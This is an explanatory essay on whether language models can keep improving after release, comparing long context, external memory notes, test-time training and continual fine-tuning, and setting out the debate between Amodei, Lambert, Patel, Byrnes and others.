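# Continual learning, test-time training and external memory: can AI models keep improving without retraining?

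## How a trained model can improve while in use

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do throughout their lives. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly lack this ability in their basic form. Once a developer finishes training a model and releases it, the model stays the same however many people use it. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a model that receives an explanation in one conversation and doesn't remember it in the next, unless the system keeps notes. Researchers and companies have several ways around this limit. Some methods store experience where the model can read it, and others continue to change the model itself. Researchers and companies disagree about how much a model can gain from each approach.

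### Training, freezing and use

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model responds to any input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. They start out random, and training sets them. The network predicts the next word of a text, a program expresses the error as a single number (the loss, L), and a procedure called gradient descent moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

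w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples. Each step changes many weights slightly. Because the same weights are used for many tasks, training on something new can damage an older ability, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI systems are usually developed. Pre-training on a huge body of data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, and the developer combines it with other software and deploys it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. At deployment the developer freezes the model's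 weights. Praising an answer doesn't change them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, the software has saved text in a separate database and copied it back into the model's input.

A trained model often does a task better when its context contains examples or earlier experience, even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts as long as the text stays in the context. The context is everything the model can read at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The largest contexts hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words). A program called the harness copies text into the context, supplies tools and decides what happens after each answer. A model that pursues a goal through a series of actions inside a harness is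 called an agent.

### The training vocabulary

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a trained model, using a smaller and more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers, such as records of successful bug fixes, and training makes similar answers more probable. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each specialised version is a separate model as large as the original. For GPT-3, each version takes another 350 gigabytes of storage.

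Adapters avoid most of this burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original weight matrix W₀ untouched and trained a correction to it, which they forced to be the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is very small. A square matrix 12,288 wide, like those in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which reduced the saved file for GPT-3 to 35 megabytes, and the quality matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. Subtracting BA from the adapted weights restores the original ones.

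In reinforcement learning the model gets no worked answer to copy. It makes attempts and receives a reward for each, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewards are checkable when a program can compute them, for instance by running a test suite. A common method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an "advantage" relative to its group:

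Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug 16 times. Four attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The passing attempts then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58, so the update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. GRPO limits each update by capping how much a change in an answer's probability can count, and by adding a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so GRPO needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, scored them with a trained reward model, and raised accuracy on the MATH collection of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

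Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. It can work with little data; the *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But the teacher must already have the ability the student is meant to learn. A model that learns in use can serve as its own teacher. One copy answers with notes in its context, and a second copy is trained to give the same answers without them. This method, called context distillation, moves what the notes conveyed into the second copy's weights.

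### Four routes from experience to later behaviour

An agent might be asked to fix 100 issues (reported bugs) in one code repository, one after another. On the first issue, the normal command for running the project's tests fails, and the agent finds, after some searching, an unusual command that works. It will need that command for every later issue, and a frozen model that started each issue from nothing would have to rediscover it 99 times. An agent can carry experience from earlier issues to later ones in four ways.

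| Route | What it keeps | Where | For how long | Who can read or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated context | The record of earlier work | The text the model reads at each step | Until the session ends or the context fills up | Anyone with the record can read it and cut a passage |
| External memory | Notes, code, strategies | Files or a database outside the model | Until a person or the agent changes them | Anyone with access can read them and delete one line |
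| Test-time training | Changes to some weights | A temporary copy or an adapter | Usually until the input or task is finished | Nobody can read it as text; the operator resets the weights |
| Continual fine-tuning | Lasting changes to weights | The deployed model or its adapter | Until later training overwrites them | Nobody can read it as text; the holder of the weights can restore a saved copy and lose everything since |

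**Accumulated context.** The harness keeps the record of issue 1 and adds issue 2 beneath it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn over a sequence of tasks, includes a system that keeps the whole history this way until the context overflows. On issue 2, the test command from issue 1 is still in the context. By issue 100, the context is probably full. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tests two rules for this situation, which either drop the oldest episodes or stop adding new ones. The test command would probably survive under both rules. Adding no new episodes preserves issue 1, and dropping the oldest still leaves issue 99, where the agent used the command again. But dropping the oldest episodes would lose a fact that mattered only on issues 1 and 100.

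**External memory.** The agent or a person writes the command down. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. Each session starts with a fresh context. The harness then loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the agent's notes. The agent opens the rest of its notes when it needs them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes similar files in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. If the command is in the part that always loads, the agent has it in context for issue 100 just as it does for issue 2.

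Larger stores have to be searched, and *Cortex* (2026) notes that the search may miss knowledge whose relevance is not clear from the current request. For example, a bug report about misread dates will not mention the test commands needed to check the fix. Stored records do give people more control than weights. *Panini* (2026) points out that people can check, correct or remove separate records one at a time, whereas weights offer no built-in way to trace a piece of knowledge to its source or retract it alone.

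**Test-time training.** The agent's attempts at issue 1 immediately become training data, and an update makes the successful ones more probable, including the unusual command. Most such methods train for one input, one task or a fixed set of tasks and then reset, as Mirtaheri and colleagues observe. In-place TTT, one of eight methods that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares, resets between inputs. An agent that is reset after every issue might do better on issue 1 but would begin issue 2 without the command. Mirtaheri and colleagues instead kept one adapter for a whole series of tasks, which could leave the agent with a tendency to type the command on later issues. An update that is never reset is a kind of continual fine-tuning, so there is no sharp line between the two. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods of this sort blur the distinction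 between training and use, and bring back forgetting and instability.

**Continual fine-tuning.** *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps training its Composer model while people use it. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a trial with live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. In a cycle like this, issue 2 may well arrive before the update, and a discovery in one repository is a tiny part of the data. By issue 100 the model might type the command unprompted, but it might also type it in other people's repositories, where it is wrong, because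 all users share one set of weights. A separate adapter for each repository would prevent that, but each adapter would have to be trained and stored.

### Facts, procedures and general skill

The test command is a short fact about a setting, true of this repository and probably useless in the next. The agent may also learn a procedure that works here, such as reproducing the bug in a small test, running that test with the unusual command, changing the code and then running the whole suite. Or it may gain a general skill, such as finding the cause of a bug in code it has never seen. The evidence for general skill would be a higher score in a different repository, where the command and the procedure no longer help.

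Text can hold facts, and it can hold procedures when someone can spell out the steps. Anthropic's documentation tells users to keep build commands in the file that loads every session and to move multi-step procedures into "skills", which load when a task calls for them. Whether text can hold general skill is disputed. Someone good at debugging can write down some advice, but a frozen model may already have that advice and lack the ability to apply it. *Cortex*, which trains a model on experience first captured as text, assumes that the model can already use that text in its context. It acknowledges that experience which text cannot convey may need other ways of learning. Weights can in principle hold facts, procedures and general skill, since whatever skill a model has at release is in its weights, but changing thousands of numbers is a clumsy way to store one command.

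An agent can have the right fact and act on it without doing its job better, which matters when interpreting a score. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents files of notes about a repository. The agents followed the notes. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. But they did not reliably fix more issues. Files written by a model slightly lowered success, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the work more expensive.

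Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a setup similar to the 100-issue example, using 22 issues from xarray, a Python library. The agent succeeded 13.4% of the time when its experience was erased before every task. It succeeded 39.4% of the time when earlier attempts and their test results were kept in context, using the best of the rules they tried for keeping them. Gloaguen and colleagues got different results, probably in part because their files mostly described a repository, while these records showed what happened when the agent tried to repair it. The two studies also used different models. With its earlier attempts in context, the agent also spent fewer turns searching the code, which is consistent with it reusing facts and procedures specific to the library. Every issue came from that library, so it is unknown whether the agent became better at debugging in general.

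### The fixed-weight loop

Context and external memory can help a model improve, not just recall old facts, without changing its weights. Suppose that after issue 10 the agent writes a script that prepares the test environment and picks the right tests for whichever file it has changed. The script lets it try more repairs per issue, and from those attempts it compiles a list of modules that tend to break together, which speeds up its work on later issues. This is a fixed-weight loop, a cycle in which a frozen model's outputs, such as notes, tools, code or results, help it do better in the next round. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* lists what can change around the model in such a loop: retrieved documents and memories, instructions and examples, programs that chain several model calls, and the harness, including the agent's own code.

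A fixed-weight loop matters most to people who have access to a model but cannot carry out the large-scale training of a successor. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so this describes nearly everyone. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can still fine-tune it, and adapters reduce the computing resources required, although Hu and colleagues still needed 350 gigabytes of chip memory to train one for GPT-3. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally cannot change its weights unless the vendor sells that service, as Google does with adapters for its Gemini models. The loop needs only the model's answers, somewhere to keep files, and money to keep the model running.

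If the gains from such a loop fade after a few rounds, a model's ability at release is a fair guide to what its holders can get out of it, apart from local knowledge. But if each round makes the next more productive, tests before release will understate what the same weights can do a year later, especially if the improvement does not level off at a ceiling set by the starting model. Restrictions on large training runs would not stop that growth. A developer who had published the weights could not stop it either, because, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, nobody can recall them.

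## The case that long context and written notes are enough

Some people who build language models think a frozen model with a long context and good notes can do most of what people want from one that learns on the job. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reached a similar view by a different argument. Both expect broad training beforehand, plus plenty of relevant text at the time of use, to produce much the same results as human learning, though neither thinks models learn the way people do.

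### Amodei's argument

Amodei made his case in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel, a podcaster, considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to useful AI. His video editors learn his tastes and his audience's over many months, and he asked when a model would learn that kind of skill on the job.

Much of Amodei's answer is that a model already knows a lot before it starts a job. Pre-training and reinforcement learning cover far more subjects than any one person knows; his examples include samurai history, baseball and electronics. The skills also carry over to new tasks. Amodei recalls giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. As developers broaden reinforcement learning, he expects it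 to generalise in the same way, so they won't need to build a training exercise for every skill. If he is right, a model has less to learn on the job than a new employee does.

In-context learning has to supply the rest, such as one company's habits and history. Amodei compares it to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He says that a million tokens is a lot, and that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. At 250 words a minute, that many words would take about 67 hours, or more than eight working days.

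Amodei's main example is programming. Patel suggested that coding agents do well because a codebase is a kind of written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei replied that this supports his own view. A new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, and if a model gets the same understanding by reading the code, it has done its on-the-job learning in context. He added that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, though this is his impression of his own company's product rather than a measurement.

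The example extends to other jobs only if what an experienced worker knows is written down somewhere or the model can learn it by asking. Amodei thinks this holds for video editing, where a capable enough model would study Patel's earlier interviews, the edit history and online reactions, and would ask Patel and his staff questions. He says one obstacle is that models do not yet operate a computer reliably enough.

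Patel also objected that context lengths had grown little for about two years, and that people report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts and then find room in the chips' memory to serve them. He suggested that the poor results may come from training a model on short contexts and then running it with long ones.

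He concluded that training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning a vast number of AI systems working at the level of the best human experts. He was not sure, but he expected the two methods to provide a large fraction of it and to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He took the same position that month with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026), calling himself a sceptic about whether continual learning is necessary while admitting that nobody knows yet. He also wondered whether leaving it out might make AI systems safer.

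Separately from this argument, Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of solving continual learning, in the sense of a single model learning on the job, within a year or two. Transformer quotes him saying earlier, in August 2025, that the problem may be less difficult than it seems, and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Context could turn out to be enough even if Amodei's forecast is wrong. The forecast could also come true without anyone updating a deployed model's weights, because the one method he described to Patel was to make the context longer.

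### Training models to keep notes

Even a long context eventually fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes what could happen then. The essayist assumes that researchers make no breakthrough in updating weights during use, because such updates either cause catastrophic forgetting or have too little data to teach much. A day's work provides little training data but is still worth recording, so in this scenario the model writes two kinds of text at the end of each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for communicating in German, stay in the context permanently. Longer documentation is saved to a disk, where later copies of the model can consult it.

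Products such as ChatGPT and Claude already work roughly like this, and the essayist admits that the results are mixed. Writing a useful note is hard because the model has to separate what it has just learned from what a fresh copy would already know, then guess how that copy will understand a few words. Models can also misuse the notes they read. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept working an irrelevant note about apples into its answers, while Claude ignored the note.

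The essayist's remedy is to train models in note-keeping before release, using reinforcement learning. A model does a task and writes its notes, and fresh copies then attempt further tasks with those notes in context. The reward depends on how well all of them do, with a penalty for long notes. The essay contains no formula, but one version would be:

R = s₀ + s₁ + … + sₙ − λ · m/C

Here s₀ is the score on the original task, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the copies that receive the notes, m is the length of the notes, C is the length of the context, and λ sets the size of the length penalty. Suppose five copies attempt five more tasks, scoring 1 for each success. Two succeed without notes, and four succeed with a good note. The note adds 2 to the reward, minus the small length penalty, so training makes such notes more likely. Training also makes the copies better at using them.

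The essayist guesses that about 89% of the further tasks should resemble the original, 10% should be quite different and 1% should be identical. The different ones teach a model to ignore notes that don't apply. Longer sequences of tasks would also reward a model for correcting or deleting old notes. The weights change during this training and then stay fixed, so the released model is frozen but has practised keeping notes.

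The essayist had not tested the scheme and calls it a sketch, but part of it is close to existing practice. When an agent's context fills up, the harness can have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The essayist observes that leading companies already try to improve these summaries. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) treats written memory as a way for Claude to learn from experience. It describes the same difficulty: Claude must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's answer includes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

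The essayist separates having the right information from being more intelligent. Notes provide information, while gains in intelligence arrive only with the next model. An invented example shows how the two could fit together. A model has a context of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the task at hand. It completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, so the other half lasts

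500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer has released a better model, which takes over the notes, shortens them and carries on. If most memories only point to longer documents, 1,000 tokens a day might be enough, and the space would last 500 days. If the interval between models shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the process would be hard to tell apart from continual learning. But that would require a stream of newly trained models, which only a few developers could supply.

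The essayist guesses that people need to move what they learn into long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and that a model that can hold a million tokens may not need to. A commenter replied that people who rely on notes stop remembering, and that experts differ from beginners because their knowledge has become part of how they think. The essayist answered that a model reads perhaps 10,000 times faster than a person, so using its notes is more like remembering than looking something up. Another commenter doubted that models were on course to learn a game such as chess from their context. The essayist replied that Claude can play an invented game, with mistakes, after reading the rules and some sample games, and then proposed a thought experiment in which Claude writes down its mistakes and the reasons for them. A fresh copy with those notes should play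 better, and a more intelligent model should write better notes.

### Lambert's argument from aircraft

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Lambert objects to using human learning as the standard for AI. He is responding to an essay in which Patel complained that no amount of adjusting a model's instructions makes it improve as an employee would. Lambert compares the AI industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He argues that language models will not learn continually in the way that people do, but systems built around them will. If developers just keep scaling what they have, he says, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

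He reasons that human work takes a great deal of context and quick thinking, and that models are improving at both. He cites his own experience that ChatGPT's memory had become much better, but one user's impression is weak support for such a strong conclusion. He also expected more powerful models to make that memory seem magical within 18 months.

Lambert made the point more concretely in early 2026, on Lex Fridman's *State of AI in 2026*. An editor who is told about a mistake will not repeat it, and he agrees that a language model cannot change itself like that. But he thinks many users give models too little context. A writer, for example, could supply every blog post they have published and a description of the style they like. With enough such material, a very capable model would have "the appearance of learning fast". That may be enough for an employer who sees only the finished work.

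Cost is another argument for text over weight updates. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who appeared with Lambert, said that updating a model's weights for each user would be too expensive even for OpenAI. The LessWrong essayist adds that a customer with personally adjusted weights might have to repeat the work whenever a new model came out, whereas notes can be carried over. Raschka was less optimistic than Lambert, though, as he thought that text in the context conveys preferences and earlier knowledge but does not give the model new capabilities.

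Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in support of Lambert, but Mowshowitz makes a different claim. He argues that language models could transform society even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether reading and note-taking can replace learning. The same applies to Amodei's remark about trillions of dollars.

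### How much experience fits in a context

Vladimir Nesov, who often comments on AI at LessWrong, worked out in 2025 what Amodei's suggestion would require. Suppose that a job produces 30,000 tokens a day worth keeping, which is roughly 22,000 words. A context of 15 million tokens would then hold

15,000,000 / 30,000 = 500 days

of work. Nesov considered that more than enough to get from the first day in a job to knowing what one is doing, provided that the job consists mostly of text. The model would not need to recall every word. It would be enough to use the material as a person uses a book read a year ago, keeping the skill and forgetting the sentences.

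Contexts of that length are not available yet. At the same rate, two million tokens hold 67 days. Lambert told Fridman that he expected contexts to reach two or five million tokens during 2026, and five million would hold 167 days. He thought 100 million would take a true breakthrough. Lambert is more concerned about this than Amodei, because very long training texts are scarce and doubling the training length takes about twice the computation. Recursive language models, which Raschka described, may offer a way around the limit. The model splits a long job into parts and calls a language model on each, which saves memory and can be more accurate than reading everything at once.

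The model would also have to be very selective to store only 30,000 tokens a day. In the LessWrong example, a single task uses about 500,000 tokens, so ten tasks a day produce five million. An unedited record would fill Nesov's 15 million tokens in three days. To make them last 500 days, the model could keep only 0.6% of what it processes, and it would have to choose what to keep without knowing what later tasks will need. Even with a very long context, then, a model depends heavily on the quality of its notes.

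Nesov does not think this is enough for every kind of skill. In a later reply to the LessWrong essay, he agreed that models can learn the rules of chess in context, but saw no sign that they were on track to learn to play like the best humans that way.

### What the view predicts

If Amodei and Lambert are right, an agent should keep improving as it accumulates experience, until it is about as useful as an experienced person. Its gain from experience is its score with that experience minus its score as a stateless baseline, which is the same system with its experience erased before every task. The gain can level off eventually, since employees' improvement does too. But if an agent improved over its first ten tasks and then did no better after 500, a context of 15 million tokens would help little more than a short one, and Amodei's comparison with six months in a job would not hold.

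Better models should also be better at keeping and using notes. The essayist attributes the weakness of present memory systems to models that are not yet intelligent enough, so notes should help a stronger model more, even in the same harness. But a stronger model also scores higher without notes, which leaves less room for notes to help. The fairest tasks for comparing models therefore depend on facts that no model could have seen in training, such as the test command of a private repository.

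This view does not imply that a frozen model will become more intelligent through use. The essayist expects gains in intelligence only from new training runs, and Amodei and Lambert both assume that developers will keep scaling their models. If developers stopped training new models, these arguments would still give reason to expect a model to know more and more about its job, but much less reason to expect it to keep getting better at jobs it has never seen.

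## The case that lasting skill requires changing the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, whose questions prompted Amodei's argument, has defended the opposite view since 2025. He thinks AI systems will not do whole jobs as well as people until their experience changes the model itself. He has argued for this three times, but his arguments do not all support the same conclusion.

### From coaching to the saxophone

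Patel (2025) wrote in June of that year that he had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves, but with a model he could only reword the instructions. He did not think reinforcement learning could replace this kind of learning, because his editors had not needed a practice environment for each part of their work, and he doubted that a model could soon build good ones for itself.

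Some of Patel's evidence counts against this view. When he wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. He rewrote each one and showed the model his version, and its suggestions became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. The text of the session did convey a feel for his style, but it wasn't kept. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed saving a set of such exchanges and loading them next time. Patel also complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary that replaced the full session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, though he didn't know whether that worked yet. Better notes might fix both problems.

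*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that sell AI companies environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work is not close. He gives an example from a dinner, where a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. But it isn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a single lab prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, and Patel thinks most jobs are full of such tasks.

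This dilemma is not strict. Teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it, as Patel concedes for browsers and terminals. Amodei would also deny that the practice is pointless, because he expects broad practice to produce a model that can learn a new job from its context. The macrophage example shows that the model has to learn something in the lab, but not that it has to store what it learns in its weights. The biologist could put labelled pictures of the lab's slides into the context instead.

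Patel's August 2026 argument, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, does address where the learning is stored. In his June 2025 version of the saxophone analogy, a teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next. In the new version, the students write the notes themselves. A beginner tries to play for one session and writes down what she learned, then another beginner reads the notes and tries. Patel argues that even an infinite line of students could not write notes that would let a newcomer play proficiently on the first try: "At some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain." This version is stronger because it allows unlimited effort on the notes and has the learners write them, as an agent does when it writes notes for later sessions.

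### The argument step by step

Patel tells a story rather than listing premises, but the argument seems to be this:

1. A frozen model that starts a new session has nothing from earlier sessions except the records that someone kept.
2. Some skills cannot be put into words that a reader could act on without practice.
3. Whole jobs require skills of that kind.
4. Practice gives lasting skill only by changing the learner, and in a neural network that means changing the weights.

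Therefore a frozen model cannot learn to do whole jobs as well as people do, however good its notes are.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some skills cannot be put into words a learner can use. A saxophone manual can accurately describe what to do with the lips and the breath, and a beginner who understands every sentence will still squeak. Few people would dispute this about the saxophone, but playing it involves muscles, and Patel needs the claim to hold for editing video or keeping a company's accounts. He says he expects it to hold for many workplace skills, but he gives no office example as clear as the saxophone.

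An obvious reply, in line with Amodei's argument, is that a frozen model is not a beginner, because it learned so much in training. A fairer comparison might be a line of professional saxophonists, each reading notes on how a particular band likes to play a tune. They could do very well on the first try. Mowshowitz adds that every student in the line is the same student in the same mental state, so the person writing the notes can test repeatedly which words work. The notes can also run to millions of tokens, and the reader can use tools. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. A frozen model could run that program without any feel for the instrument.

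To answer this reply, the argument has to be about a trained model instead of a novice. It must identify a skill that a job requires but the model did not learn in training, and that the model cannot exercise from notes or replace with a program. An experiment could test for such a skill. An agent would attempt a task hundreds of times and keep notes, while a copy of it was trained on the same attempts. If the agent with notes levelled off well below the trained copy, and better notes did not close the gap, Patel would have an example of such a skill.

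### Concepts the model has never met

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a version of the argument that this reply does not answer, because his imaginary model has had all the usual training except in one subject. In the discussion of his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he supposes that a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. The finished model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context, along with tricky questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

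Byrnes bases this on how a language model computes. The model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Within one pass, each layer can build only on the layers below it. A reader also has to learn a textbook's ideas in order, since understanding eigenvectors requires knowing matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks the model runs out of layers before it can work through such a sequence. The next pass uses the same weights, so the book is as unintelligible as before. A human student changes as she reads, and after some weeks she begins to understand sentences that were gibberish to her. Byrnes argues that sending her notes back to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because they would be another textbook she had to learn from.

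A commenter objected that a model is not confined to one pass. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out up to L × T steps in sequence. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is a million steps. But the top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only through the choice of token, which carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The commenter thinks this may be enough, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and the stored results of reading them would then serve the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only more text, which the model still has to understand within a single pass.

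Both agree that current models would fail the test, but they disagree about what more training could achieve. They may also disagree about how often the problem comes up. The commenter suspects that automating AI research would not require learning on that scale, because the field's main concepts are already in the training data. Byrnes thinks, contrary to Amodei's impression of Claude Code, that models do struggle in private codebases with many interdependent quirks, but he offers no measurement either.

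Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, apply similar reasoning to ordinary company knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin argues that people who must look up basic facts before each step of their thinking won't get very far. Biderman imagines an AI lab that has to win a mathematics olympiad in a week. He thinks it would launch a training job rather than catalogue textbooks for the model to consult. He also says that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens that would take the best general models 100,000. These are reasons to think that training works better or more efficiently than notes, which is a weaker claim than Patel's, and they come from a company that sells the training. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, also starts from the weaker claim, that in-context learning alone typically can't match the gains from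 updating weights, and then combines the two.

### What else a learner has to do

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets requirements for it that go beyond changing the weights. Liu (2020) defined on-the-job learning as a process in which the agent discovers new tasks and gathers training data on its own, and learns the tasks without interrupting its work. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) contrasted this with the usual practice, in which engineers decide when to retrain a system and do it offline. In January 2026, Liu told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from whatever it encounters, figure out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old memories.

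A video editor whose clips are doing badly can do all of this without being given a dataset. She suspects her openings are too slow, watches some successful clips to check, and starts cutting openings differently, without forgetting how to fix the sound.

Liu argues that recent architectures can't do the same. People still feed them neatly packaged data, and the algorithms need careful design to determine which parts of the model to update and when. When several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one is making the mistakes. He said Nested Learning, a Google design in which some weights change faster than others, probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Cursor updates Composer frequently, but it doesn't meet his standard either, because its engineers decide what to collect and what to reward.

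But an agent with frozen weights could also look for evidence and identify its problem. Of Liu's requirements, only the one about overwriting mainly concerns the weights. His list is good evidence for Patel's complaint that current systems don't learn the way employees do, but weaker evidence on whether notes could ever be enough.

Much the same is true of Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called continual learning "an important and correct thing" for Patel to have advocated. He said that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence starting out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

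Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does very well after 100 and will probably have the better career, and he likens models to the first. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn because she can already tell how badly she is driving. He says this kind of inner judgement plays little part in how developers train models now. He expects current methods to make some progress and then "peter out", and thinks a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. He has ideas about the missing principle but would not discuss them. His student example leaves open where the learning would be stored, so he supports Patel on the need to learn on the job but not clearly on the need to change weights.

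### Whether anyone knows how to change them

The claim that weights must change is separate from the claim that nobody yet knows how to change them safely and repeatedly. Patel held both in 2025. In June he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models, and gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. In December he expected early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. If he is right about both claims, frozen models with notes will fall short of experienced employees for years. If weights must change and developers already know how to do it, the shortfall could end soon, but only for people who can train the model or pay someone who can.

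Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, argues that a system that learns continuously has to move information into its weights, because a longer context takes up more and more memory. It considers continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow, fixed tasks such as summarising documents or extracting data, since companies can already collect data and fine-tune on it continuously. Such tasks are very different from the work of Patel's editors, which changes from day to day. Biderman and Lin go further, as Engram already trains adapters on the documents and conversations of whole teams, but they too say the field needs breakthroughs.

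Others think the obstacle is smaller, though they don't insist that changing the weights is the only way to overcome it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that developers could start crudely by fine-tuning the model again every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He gave a 50% chance of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can imitate. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he sees these as differences of degree that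 are shrinking. He also finds it very plausible that better continual learning will build on in-context learning.

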